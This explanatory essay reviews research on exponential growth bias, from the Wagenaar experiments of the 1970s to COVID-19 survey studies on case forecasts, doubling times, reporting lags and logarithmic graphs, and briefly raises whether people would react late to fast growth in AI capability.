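# Exponential growth neglect in early COVID-19 decisions, and whether it would slow reactions to AI

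## Exponential growth and why people underestimate it

Exponential growth neglect means judging a threat by its present level and not by its growth. The best-known example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February and early March 2020, most countries outside China had counted few cases, and many governments and citizens waited because the counts were low, even though they were doubling every few days. Psychologists had by then spent 45 years measuring a related error called exponential growth bias, in which people who intuitively estimate the future size of an exponentially growing quantity usually guess far too low. Governments also had old data, poor estimates of the growth rate and their own reasons to wait, so this bias may not fully explain the late decisions of 2020. The question now is whether people would also react late to artificial intelligence (AI), since some measures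 of what AI systems can do have also doubled at a fairly steady pace.

### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially when every equal period multiplies it by the same factor. Write N0 for the number of cases at the start and d for the doubling time, the time the number takes to double. The number of cases after t days is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

and the daily growth rate is 2^(1/d) − 1. A doubling time of three days means growth of 26% a day; a doubling time of a week means about 10%.

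Suppose a country has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. After 30 days it will have doubled ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, to 102,400 cases. An observer who sees 100 new cases in the first three days and expects another 100 every three days would predict 1,100.

| Day | Cases doubling every three days | Straight line from the first three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
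| 6 | 400 | 300 |
| 9 | 800 | 400 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 21 | 12,800 | 800 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

The two columns stay close for most of the first week. On day 6 they differ by 100 cases, a gap that a change in testing could easily produce, so the observer has little reason to abandon the straight line. A new line drawn on day 9, when there are 800 cases and 400 of them are from the past three days, reaches 3,600 by day 30, which is still too low by a factor of 28. Subjects in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an ETH Zurich experiment from the first year of the pandemic, worked with the same growth rate, starting from 974 cases that grew by 26% a day to about a million after 30 days.

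Early growth also looks harmless because nearly all of the eventual total arrives at the end. Each doubling adds as many cases as the whole epidemic produced before it. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows liked to tell an old French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29. On day 25, it covers 3%. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes a drop of water that doubles every minute and fills Wembley Stadium in 46 minutes. At minute 39, the water still takes up less than 1% of the stadium.

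Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) point out that most exponential growth eventually meets a limit, so a logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially and then flattens, may fit better over the long run. An epidemic, for example, runs short of people to infect. But 102,400 cases are about 0.15% of a country of 67 million, so the limit has almost no effect on the curve at that stage. A change in behaviour or policy can still bend it that early.

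### What a reporting lag hides

Official figures lag behind infections because an infected person takes days to develop symptoms, and then needs a test, a result and an entry in the statistics. If this reporting lag is L days, today's figure is N(t − L), and the true number is larger by a factor of 2^(L/d), where d is the doubling time in days. If cases double every three days, the true number is 4 times the reported one with a six-day lag and 16 times with a 12-day lag, so with the longer lag, 100 reported cases would mean 1,600 infections. If cases double every six days, the true number is only 4 times the reported one with a 12-day lag. The faster an epidemic grows, the more a given reporting delay understates its size.

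A constant lag doesn't change the measured growth rate, because the reported curve is the true curve shifted L days to the right. If infections double every three days and the lag is 12 days, a health ministry can therefore measure the doubling time correctly and still underestimate the number of people infected by a factor of 16. The lag also delays evidence that a measure is working. If a lockdown stopped every new infection today, the reported total would keep rising for 12 days, to 16 times its present level, because those infections have already happened. A government that tries mild measures first must wait four doublings to see whether they work, and one week at this pace multiplies infections by five.

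### The experiments before 2020

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people a series of yearly values, for instance 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to guess intuitively what the value would be five years after the last one. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the exponential continuation is 22,026. The guesses were far lower. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) restates a simple formula that fitted them, in which people multiply by αe^(βb) when the true yearly factor is e^b. β is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account, and α is something like a general readiness to name large numbers. For most subjects, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, a β of 0.20 shrinks the yearly factor from 2.7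 to 1.2 and the forecast from 22,026 to about 400. A β of 0.04 gives a forecast of about 180. A straight line through the last two values gives 613, so the typical answer was close to linear extrapolation or below it.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found their answers precise and largely unbiased when the trend was linear. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people misjudge exponential growth because they look at the differences between successive values instead of the ratios. The early differences are tiny in a rising series but large in a falling one, so they expected the same process to be easier to judge when presented as a decline, such as population growth reported as shrinking land per person. They tested this on 35 students in Utrecht, and the median student's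 β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of students got the answers about right.

Seeing more data points made people underestimate exponential growth more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students in Leiden the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven values. Over the same five years, forecasts from seven values were about a third as large as forecasts from three. Sensitivity to growth was close to zero in every group; students who saw fewer, larger steps only felt that the answer would be large. In their duckweed study, published in 1979, people judged the spread of weed over a pond without any figures, and more frequent observations again led to worse extrapolation. None of these subjects was looking at an epidemic, but if the result carries over, a daily case count is a poor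 way to notice exponential growth.

A weakness of the number-series experiments is that a person who sees five values has to work out the growth rule and then apply it, and a low answer could come from either step. Subjects who filled in the series year by year used the same undersized multiplier each year, so Wagenaar and Timmers thought that people find the right kind of rule but give it too small a growth factor. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objected that five numbers do not determine a rule, and that an exponential continuation cannot be called "correct" unless the instructions state the rule.

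Gideon Keren's experiments on inflation, published in 1983, avoid this objection because Keren told subjects the rate. Canadian subjects learned that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the past four years, and that inflation would stay at 70% a year. They then estimated the price 13 years later. The correct answer is $3 × 1.7^13, or $2,971, but the median guess was $20.70. Adding the last year's increase of $1.24 to $3 thirteen times gives $19.12, so the typical subject did little more than repeat that increase each year instead of compounding the rate.

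Keren repeated the task with Israelis, who had lived through years of high inflation, and found that they also underestimated, but by significantly less. Jones argued that subjects had no grasp of exponential growth and were fitting a quadratic curve, which gives $55.40 for the Canadian series. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that the existing data were not enough to choose between the two accounts, and that both agreed on the effect of experience. That seems right, and the effect of experience is the part relevant to 2020. Living with fast growth reduces the underestimation but does not eliminate it, and few European or American officials had lived through a fast epidemic.

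### One parameter between a line and an exponential

Economists came to the subject through debt and savings, where compound interest is the exponential process. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), put the bias into a single number, α, which is unrelated to the α of the earlier formula. For a constant growth rate i over T periods, a person with accuracy α perceives a starting value of 1 as growing to

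(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

This is the correct exponential when α = 1 and a straight line, 1 + iT, when α = 0. In between, it is as if a share α of the growth compounds while the rest adds up without compounding. Unlike the 1975 formula, this one implies that biased people make no mistake over a single period. Levy and Tasoff's subjects had trouble with compounding, but 74% of them answered a one-period question correctly.

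In ten questions, 569 members of a representative panel of US households compared hypothetical assets. For example, they had to say what sum would equal $100 after 20 periods of growth at 10%. The correct answer is $673, while linear growth would give $300. Levy and Tasoff paid subjects for accuracy, gave them a week, and let them use calculators or ask friends. The median α was still only 0.53. A third of the subjects had an α of zero, and 4% were fully correct. Education made no difference, and neither did showing some subjects a graph of the growth beside later questions.

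At household interest rates the error is modest. At 5% over 20 periods, a person with an α of zero underestimates the final amount by 25%. The error is much larger in an epidemic. For the 100 cases growing at 26% a day, the formula gives a 30-day estimate of about 880 cases for a person with an α of zero and about 5,200 for the median person, while the true number is 102,400. These figures are illustrative, because nobody estimated these values of α on epidemics and the result depends on the length of the period in which people think. If they think in three-day periods of 100% growth, the same two people expect 1,100 and 7,500 cases. Linear estimates also appear outside financial questions. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that Americans' guesses about recent case numbers in March 2020 were, for practical purposes,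 linear.

Governments can ask modellers for help with exponential growth, but people who underestimate it may not realise they need help. Levy and Tasoff tested this in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (2017), a laboratory experiment with 96 students. The students could earn up to $25 for accuracy on a randomly drawn question, and before answering they stated what they would pay for the correct answer. Unaided students earned $11.33 on average, so the answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70. Of these students, 86% were overconfident, meaning they offered less than the answer was worth to them, and the most biased tended to be the most overconfident. Students would also have paid about $4.50 for a spreadsheet, which did not significantly raise earnings. The sample was small and consisted of students, and a cabinet with standing scientific advisers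 is in a better position than a student with no calculator.

Evidence that the bias affects real decisions comes mostly from household finance. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used US surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 and 20% has underestimated the annual rate, which is about 35% because the debt shrinks every month. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other characteristics. Levy and Tasoff consider the question an imperfect measure, since it takes several steps of arithmetic and depends on what people believe about typical rates. On their own, cleaner measure, full accuracy is associated with 55% to 90% more assets than full bias. Both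 results are correlations, and Levy and Tasoff say that theirs does not establish a cause.

### Bias, neglect and four ways to react late

These experiments measure people's estimates. Exponential growth bias is an error in those estimates, which researchers can quantify because a right answer exists. Exponential growth neglect is a feature of decisions, and a person can show it without being biased. For example, a health minister may calculate the 102,400 cases correctly but still decide to act only when reported cases pass 10,000. That minister will act on about day 20, when some 160,000 people are infected if the lag is 12 days. A minister whose estimates are badly biased may still act on day 3 because a neighbouring country has done so.

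A late decision can therefore have several causes, as the running example shows. A minister who knows that cases grow by 26% a day, but expects 26 more each day, forecasts 880 cases for day 30. This minister has failed to compound a known rate, as Keren's Canadian participants did. A minister who compounds correctly but believes that cases double every five days forecasts 6,400, a sixteenth of the true figure, because the rate is wrong. A minister who compounds correctly and knows the right doubling time can still underestimate by the same factor of 16 by ignoring the reporting lag, if the 100 reported cases are 12 days old and the minister takes them for the current number of infections.

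The remaining possibility is that decision-makers understand the growth but don't act. Closing schools and businesses does harm, the public may not comply, the law may not allow it, and some advisers may believe measures work better if they come later. Some of these reasons may be good ones, and teaching people about compound growth would not remove any of them.

A wrong doubling time and a forgotten lag can produce the same sixteenfold shortfall, so the date of a decision is little evidence of its cause. To find the cause, we have to look at what people wrote beforehand. If a document contains both a growth rate and a forecast, we can check whether the writer compounded the growth. We can compare the doubling time that planners assumed with that week's case counts. If a briefing gave the age of its data, its readers could at least have allowed for the lag. It is hardest to establish that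 someone understood the growth but didn't act, because that takes a correct forecast, made in time, by someone with the power to act on it.

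## Survey experiments during the first wave

Subjects in the older experiments mostly extended invented series of numbers or prices. In March 2020, researchers could repeat the test on a real epidemic while it was spreading. They could also test whether people who see the growth correctly become more willing to act against it, which the older work had left open. To get answers quickly, most of these researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its users are not a random sample of any country, and some answer without reading the question.

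### Three American experiments

The psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three experiments in the second half of March 2020, each with different American participants, and published them as *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In the first, participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

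These participants overestimated the number of cases on Tuesday and underestimated how fast it had climbed since. If they had simply thought the epidemic was small, they would have guessed too low on every day. Conservatives' estimates formed a flatter curve than liberals' (P = 0.006 for the difference in curvature), partly because conservatives guessed higher for the early days. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump, who had repeatedly pointed to the low number of American cases. But they measured participants' ideology, not what participants had heard from the president, and conservatives would have produced the same flat curve if they had followed the daily figures less closely.

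That doubt applies to liberals too, because recalling last week's counts is a different task from forecasting next week's. Someone who remembers one figure from the news and fills in the other days around it will produce a flat line, even if they could extrapolate perfectly.

The second experiment repeated the recall task for 17 to 23 March, but some participants, chosen at random, first read a three-sentence warning. According to the warning, many people wrongly imagine that cases rise at a constant pace, when in fact the number of patients in the United States "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". Participants who read this gave more steeply curved estimates than the control group and were more supportive of social distancing (P = 0.019). However, the warning also gave the doubling rate, which some participants may not have known. The extra support could therefore have come from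 learning the rate, or just from reading an alarming fact, rather than from compounding growth more accurately.

In the third experiment, all participants read that there were currently about 50,000 cases and that the number doubled every three days. They then estimated the number 15 days later. One group gave its estimate immediately, while the other first guessed the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher on average, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). A mediation analysis, which tests whether one effect runs through another, linked the extra support to the higher estimates (P = 0.011). Because both groups knew the growth rate, ignorance of it cannot explain the difference between them. Of all the experiments from that month, this one comes closest to isolating a failure to compound a known rate.

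Comparing the two groups doesn't completely isolate neglect of exponential growth. Participants in the stepwise group worked through prompts such as "If yesterday's number (50k) doubles by Saturday", so they had to assume that the doubling would continue. The others knew only that cases were currently doubling, and could reasonably expect closures to slow the growth. Five doublings of 50,000 make 1.6 million, but the actual American count on 11 April, two days after the 15-day period ended, was 556,676. A participant who guessed 500,000 would have looked badly biased even though the guess was close to the actual count.

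### A replication with German students

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the stepwise experiment in Germany at the end of November 2020. They expected a weaker bias because most of the participants, all political science students, were in their first semester and had recently studied mathematics at school, and because German politicians had been talking about exponential growth for months. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number for 9 April without a calculator. A random group of 61 also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had space to write down the intermediate results. Their mean estimate was 142% higher than that of the 63 students without this help.

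So months of hearing about exponential growth had not taught the students to calculate it. The replication also makes the American result more credible, despite problems in the original data. In that data, Jäckle and Ettensperger found that 37 of 330 participants had answered 500,000 or more at the first step, which only required doubling 50,000. They suspect that 10% to 15% of the sample had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Careless guesses can be too high by millions but cannot fall below zero, so they push averages up. The exact figure of 173% is therefore unreliable, but a similar effect appeared among students whose answers showed no such pattern.

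Lammers and colleagues reported the gains in support as significance levels, not as points on a scale, so the German study gives a better idea of their size. After making their estimates, the students rated four measures from 1 to 10. Those who had received help approved of contact restrictions more, by about 0.8 points after adjusting for political orientation and other characteristics (P = 0.037 in a simple comparison). The groups did not differ significantly on closing restaurants, compulsory masks or hybrid teaching in schools. Jäckle and Ettensperger find this pattern plausible because it is easy to see how fewer contacts slow a virus, while masks already had wide support. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. Testing four outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive, and the usual correction for four tests would require a P value below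 0.0125.

In another difference from the American version, only the assisted students learned that they should keep doubling, so the experiment mixes a hint about the rule with help in applying it. Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge this, but reply that by November 2020 practically every student had heard that the virus spreads exponentially. Their control group gives reason to doubt that this was enough, since students can know that the virus spreads exponentially without recognising from two numbers that they should keep doubling.

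### Forecasts for money

Two experiments by economists tested forecasting directly and paid for accuracy. The first, reported in *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020), recruited 334 MTurk users in 43 countries. Participants saw three successive weeks of case numbers from a real but unnamed country and predicted the numbers for weeks 4 and 5. Each participant made forecasts for two of four countries (Germany, the United States, France and Spain) at an early and a later phase. A forecast within 5% of the true number could earn a 25-cent bonus.

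In the early phase, the average true counts were 1,540 in week 4 and 9,189 in week 5, while the median forecasts were 521 and 1,081. In the later phase, the true counts were 17,450 and 55,934, and the median forecasts were 9,500 and 18,000. The forecasts curved upwards, but they were closer to a straight line than to the real path. Banerjee and colleagues measured the bias on a logarithmic scale, as the share of the coming growth that a participant missed. This measure is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a forecast of no growth. The median was 0.42 for week 4 and 0.46 for week 5.

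Banerjee and colleagues measured bias by comparing each forecast with the count that followed, rather than with an exponential continuation of the three numbers on the screen. If an outbreak sped up after week 3, someone who compounded correctly would still have forecast too little and been counted as biased. The measure therefore combines failure to compound with failure to foresee a change in the growth rate.

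Participants also answered questions about their own country, which addresses the worry about memory. The median participant knew the current number of detected cases almost exactly, though some no doubt looked it up. Yet participants expected too little growth, and their median forecast for the following week was about 40% too low.

Apart from any error about growth, participants also seem to have made little allowance for the reporting lag. On average, they put the true number of infections only 10% above the official count. When cases double every three days, they grow by 10% in about ten hours, so this estimate amounts to treating the official figures as less than half a day old. The wording of the question leaves some doubt about this reading, because it described the infected as carriers who had not yet been tested. If participants meant to add these carriers to the official count,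 they believed there were about twice as many infections as cases, which corresponds to a lag of a little over three days. On either reading, their estimate was far below what a 12-day lag would imply, which is 16 times as many infections as cases.

More surprisingly, the bias was larger where the outbreak was further along. Participants in countries with fewer than 100 cases missed 35% of the growth, while those in countries with 1,000 or more missed 57%. Keren had found that Israelis who had lived with high inflation did better than Canadians, and Lammers and colleagues suggested that news of a fast-growing virus had made people more ready to learn about exponential growth. Both would suggest a smaller bias in countries with more cases. Banerjee and colleagues call their result perplexing and speculate that hope or optimism might explain it. They compared different people in different countries,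 so the difference may have little to do with the epidemic itself, but it doesn't support the idea that people learn to expect exponential growth after living through a few weeks of it.

### Four ways to correct a forecast

*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) reports the second paid experiment, which tested ways to correct the bias among 700 MTurk users in India. Participants saw the American case counts for 7, 12 and 17 March (338, 1,312 and 4,661), without being told the country, and predicted the count on day 35 (11 April). They were randomly assigned to a baseline group, one of four corrections, or a sixth group whose task did not mention the virus.

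| Group | What participants did or saw | Mean forecast for day 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One forecast from the counts for days 0, 5 and 10 | 33,325 |
| Steps | Forecasts for days 15, 20, 25 and 30 first | 118,844 |
| Feedback in numbers | Steps, with the true count and their own error after each | 495,668 |
| Feedback in graphs | The same feedback as a graph | 500,233 |
| Model range | Steps, with a 90% range from an exponential model at each | 480,460 |
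| Actual count | | 556,676 |

A participant who added the last five-day increase, 3,349, five more times would have arrived at 21,406. The baseline forecast was only somewhat higher, and it was too low by a factor of 17 even though the epidemic slowed down. This helps answer the objection that people may sensibly expect an epidemic to slow. Had the count kept multiplying by the factor of the last five days shown, it would have passed 2.6 million by day 35. The sixth group saw a neutral series of numbers, each 2.87 times the one before, and forecast it in steps. Banerjee and Majumdar found no significant difference between these forecasts and those for the virus, even though participants had no reason to expect a lockdown or a vaccine to slow the neutral series.

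Working in steps more than tripled the forecast but left it at about a fifth of the true figure. Feedback and the model range brought it close to the truth, and Banerjee and Majumdar conclude that both eliminated the bias. That conclusion is too strong for feedback, because participants who received it knew the true count for day 30 when they forecast day 35. They had to look five days ahead, while the baseline group had to look 25. When Banerjee and Majumdar measured the error on each five-day step separately, they still found a smaller but significant bias in all these groups. Feedback mostly gave people newer data. In a real epidemic, that data becomes available only as cases occur, so a government that waits to see how wrong its last forecast was loses the days in between. A model forecast is available in advance, and any government with epidemiologists can publish one.

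These results look better than the older evidence. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found in that evidence that teaching sometimes reduced the bias and sometimes had almost no effect. Lammers and colleagues attribute their success to the personal importance of the virus. A simpler explanation is that participants had less to work out themselves, because the new corrections gave them the doubling time, the intermediate steps or the model's answer to the question being asked. None of the experimenters tested whether participants could later solve a different growth problem unaided.

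Apart from the neutral series, the forecasts discussed so far concern recorded cases, which rose partly because testing expanded. The American count went from 4,661 on 17 March to about 25,000 on 22 March, doubling roughly every two days, but infections were probably growing more slowly. Participants in the recall study who were thinking of infections rather than test results may have been less wrong than they looked. Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues, in *Coronavirus Perceptions and Economic Anxiety*, avoided this problem by asking Americans about a fictitious disease. As Banerjee and colleagues describe the task, one person has the disease on day 1, and every newly infected person infects two others the next day and then stops being contagious. The total is 31 on day 5, 1,023 on day 10 and more than a million on day 20. The median participant's answers were close to a straight line. The answers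 don't depend on testing, memory or the news, and the question gives the growth rule explicitly, which was Jones's condition for calling an answer wrong.

### From better estimates to support and behaviour

The evidence that people underestimated the spread is fairly strong, but the evidence that this changed their behavior is much weaker. In late March 2020, about one in four Americans opposed social distancing, so there were still people to persuade, but people can say they support a measure without following it.

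Banerjee and colleagues asked their 334 participants whether, in the past week, they had avoided gatherings, kept their distance, stayed at home, worn a mask and washed their hands often. Participants with more biased forecasts reported following these precautions less. They were also more tolerant of people who went to weddings, pubs or malls, and more satisfied with their government's response. The reduction in compliance was modest, although the study's summary calls it marked. Someone who expected no further growth scored about 0.23 standard deviations lower on reported compliance than someone with a perfect forecast. This difference just misses significance at the usual 5% level, and on its own the bias accounts for less than 1% of the variation in compliance. Banerjee and colleagues say they cannot make definitive causal claims. People who take the virus lightly for some other reason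 may both forecast low numbers and skip the precautions.

Banerjee and Majumdar did observe a decision with money at stake, though about the stock market rather than health. Each participant received 50 cents and chose how much to invest, with returns tied to the unnamed country's stock market. Participants with a larger bias invested more and were more confident that growth and unemployment would return to pre-pandemic levels within six or twelve months. This makes sense because someone who expects 33,000 cases has less reason to fear a recession than someone who expects half a million. The corrections reduced the investments and most measures of optimism.

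Because the corrections were assigned at random, they must have caused these changes. Banerjee and Majumdar also argue that the corrections worked by reducing the bias. They base this mainly on a comparison of the baseline group with the group that forecast in steps, and they assume that the steps could affect investment only by improving the forecasts. But the groups also faced different investment choices. The baseline group made one 25-day investment, while the other group made a series of five-day investments, with a fresh 50 cents each time. People may invest less over five days than over 25, whatever they think about the virus. The evidence on economic expectations doesn't have this particular flaw, although spending longer on a series of rising case numbers might make people gloomier even if their bias stayed the same.

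Two years into the pandemic, Jäckle and Waldvogel (2022) ran the best test of whether a correction changes attitudes to health measures. In *Attitudes toward Coronavirus protection measures among German school students*, they gave a similar correction to 563 people aged 12 to 26. The students still underestimated exponential growth, and the correction still reduced the error, but it had no major effect on their general approval of the measures or their willingness to take specific precautions. The sample was more than four times as large as that of the earlier German experiment, so the null result is some evidence against the 0.8-point effect that Jäckle and Ettensperger found.

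The 2022 German study does not overturn the American results from March 2020. New information plausibly has more influence on people who have not yet formed an opinion. In March 2020 most Americans were thinking about a lockdown for the first time, whereas by 2022 people had lived with the measures for two years and had probably made up their minds. Approval may also have had little room to rise. In what was probably the same survey, Jäckle and Waldvogel questioned 636 pupils around Freiburg in January and February 2022, and 77% supported compulsory masks at school (University of Freiburg, 2022).

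In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) planned a systematic review of this literature because nobody had yet brought its results together. Based on the experiments described here, a correction probably raised stated support a little in the first weeks of the American epidemic, but it is doubtful that it would have done so later. None of these researchers observed precautions directly, so it is unknown whether a correction would have changed anyone's behaviour. Among the German school students, approval and willingness rose with knowledge about the pandemic and with fear of infection. Jäckle and Waldvogel conclude that teaching that appeals to both emotion and reason is probably the best way to make young people aware of a pandemic's dangers.

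## Doubling times, time gained and graph scales

The corrections in the first-wave experiments, such as stepwise guessing, made people do extra work. An easier option is to give them the same facts in another form. A health ministry can report growth as a daily percentage or as a doubling time, and it can describe the benefit of distancing measures as cases avoided or as time gained. A newspaper can draw the same curve on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

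### One epidemic described in four ways

Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested the first two choices in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, the ETH Zurich experiment that starts from 974 cases. On 25 and 26 March 2020, while Swiss schools and non-essential shops were closed, 459 students from outside mathematics, science and engineering answered online without calculators. They read about a country where infections were growing quickly but distancing and hand-washing would slow the growth. Some students saw the fast and slow growth as daily rates of 26% and 9%, while others saw doubling times of three and eight days. Within each group, some estimated the number of infections after 30 days, and others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million.

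| Students estimated | Growth given as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, no measures | 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| | Doubling in 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Days to a million, no measures | 26% a day | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| | Doubling in 3 days | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| Cases after 30 days, with measures | 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
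| | Doubling in 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Days to a million, with measures | 9% a day | 80 | 90 | 54% |
| | Doubling in 8 days | 80 | 80 | 28% |
| Cases avoided in 30 days | 26% cut to 9% | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| | 3 days raised to 8 | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Days gained before a million | 26% cut to 9% | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| | 3 days raised to 8 | 50 | 50 | 36% |

In the "days to a million" rows, underestimating growth means giving too many days. In the last four rows, the final column counts students who underestimated the benefit of the measures.

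Students' forecasts were much more accurate when they were given doubling times. Calculating the answer from a growth rate of 26% a day requires multiplying by 1.26 thirty times, and students given only that rate made a median forecast of 15,000, about four doublings of the initial 974 cases. Students given the doubling time made a median forecast of 256,000, about eight doublings. The correct number is ten, so their forecast was still too low by a factor of four. Readers who see only a percentage can estimate the doubling time with the rule of 72, which Schonger and Sele recommend, by dividing 72 by the growth rate. This gives 8 days for 9% growth and 2.8 days for 26%, close to the true 3.

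The question about the benefit of the measures shows why time is easier to judge than cases. To find the days gained:

1. A million is about 1,027 times 974, which is roughly ten doublings.
2. Ten doublings of three days take 30 days.
3. Ten doublings of eight days take 80 days.
4. The measures gain 50 days.

To find the cases avoided:

1. Without measures, 30 days contain ten doublings, so 974 becomes 974 × 1,024, or 997,376.
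2. With measures, 30 days contain 3.75 doublings, so 974 becomes 974 × 2^3.75, or about 13,105.
3. The difference is 984,271 cases.

The second calculation is harder and magnifies mistakes. A student who counts nine doublings instead of ten gets 45 days for the time gained, which is 10% too low. The same mistake in the forecast without measures gives 498,688 cases, which is 50% too low.

The last two rows of the table make the time version look better than it is, though. Someone who underestimates growth overestimates how long both epidemics will take to reach a million cases, and can therefore overestimate the time gained. A student who added 26% or 9% of the original 974 cases each day would expect the measures to gain about 7,450 days, more than 20 years, and would count as unbiased. The plain question about days to a million is a fairer test, because there the same mistake counts as an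 underestimate of growth. With doubling times, 21% of students underestimated growth on that question, compared with 67% of those who estimated cases.

Round numbers may also partly explain some of the correct medians. Students who saw percentages gave median answers of 30, 90 and 60 days, or one, three and two months. Students who saw doubling times gave median answers of 30, 80 and 50 days, which looks more like the result of counting.

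### Misjudging the effect of slower growth

A government deciding on a lockdown has to compare how an epidemic would grow with and without the measures. In their 2021 paper, Schonger and Sele found that the students who estimated cases got this comparison wrong more often than a plain forecast. The students were mostly studying subjects such as law, medicine and architecture, and the paper describes them as people who might one day hold elected office or staff hospitals. Most also knew about the bias, since 83% of those who saw growth rates and 91% of those who saw doubling times thought that most other participants had answered too low. But they said this after giving their own answers, and may have thought they were exceptions.

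A student who expects 250,000 cases without measures and 15,000 with them should say that the measures avoid 235,000. Most students gave a smaller number than their own forecasts implied. Schonger and Sele estimate by regression that, among students who answered the question about measures first, the stated benefit was 37% of the implied benefit when growth was expressed as a rate and 14% when it was expressed as a doubling time. So doubling times improved students' forecasts much more than their judgments of what the measures would achieve.

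These percentages are probably too low because the regression removed some of the largest answers. It left out anyone whose figure for cases avoided was as high as their forecast without measures. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* also reports a simpler count without this problem. Most students who answered the question about measures first still gave a smaller benefit than their forecasts implied (66% of those shown growth rates and 76% of those shown doubling times).

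The order of the questions made a large difference. When students made the two forecasts first, the stated benefit rose to 69% of the implied benefit with growth rates and 81% with doubling times. A person can therefore forecast both outcomes reasonably well and still undervalue the measures, unless something prompts them to compare the two.

### What people see on a logarithmic axis

Equal distances represent equal numbers of cases on a linear scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and the line bends downwards when growth slows. If 100 cases double every three days, they reach 3,200 on day 15 and 102,400 on day 30. The day 15 figure is at 3% of the full height of a linear graph of the whole month, but halfway up a logarithmic graph that runs from 100 to 102,400. Many newspapers used logarithmic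 graphs in spring 2020, and so did the governments of Ontario and British Columbia at press conferences. People who graph AI capability also have to choose between the two scales.

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked whether deaths had increased more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April. On the linear graph 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% on the logarithmic graph, which is worse than chance. Deaths rose by a larger number in the second period but by a smaller percentage, so the increase looked smaller on the logarithmic graph. The gap was wider for a fictitious infection, where the regression results imply that about 92% answered correctly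 on the linear graph and 10% on the logarithmic one.

Respondents also forecast total deaths for 25 April. The average forecast was 63,429 with the linear graph and 71,250 with the logarithmic one; the true figure was 54,256. Both groups guessed too high, the opposite of exponential growth bias, because the American epidemic was slowing by then. A reader commenting on the team's article for the London School of Economics, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), noted that the logarithmic axis had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000. This may explain why forecasts were higher with that graph. The latest total, 39,014, was 59% of the way between the two marks. Anyone who read that gap as linear would have put current deaths at about 63,000 and added the coming week's deaths to that.

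Romano and colleagues also report that the scale changed policy preferences, but their evidence for this is weak. A simple comparison of the two groups showed no significant difference in support for closing businesses (P = 0.62), preferred reopening date (P = 0.46), willingness to wear a mask (P = 0.97) or support for a tax to pay for masks (P = 0.78). These differences became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including the answers to the comprehension questions. The scale had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference between randomly assigned groups where none existed. The adjusted results are also hard to interpret, because people who saw the linear graph supported closing businesses less but wanted them to stay closed for longer.

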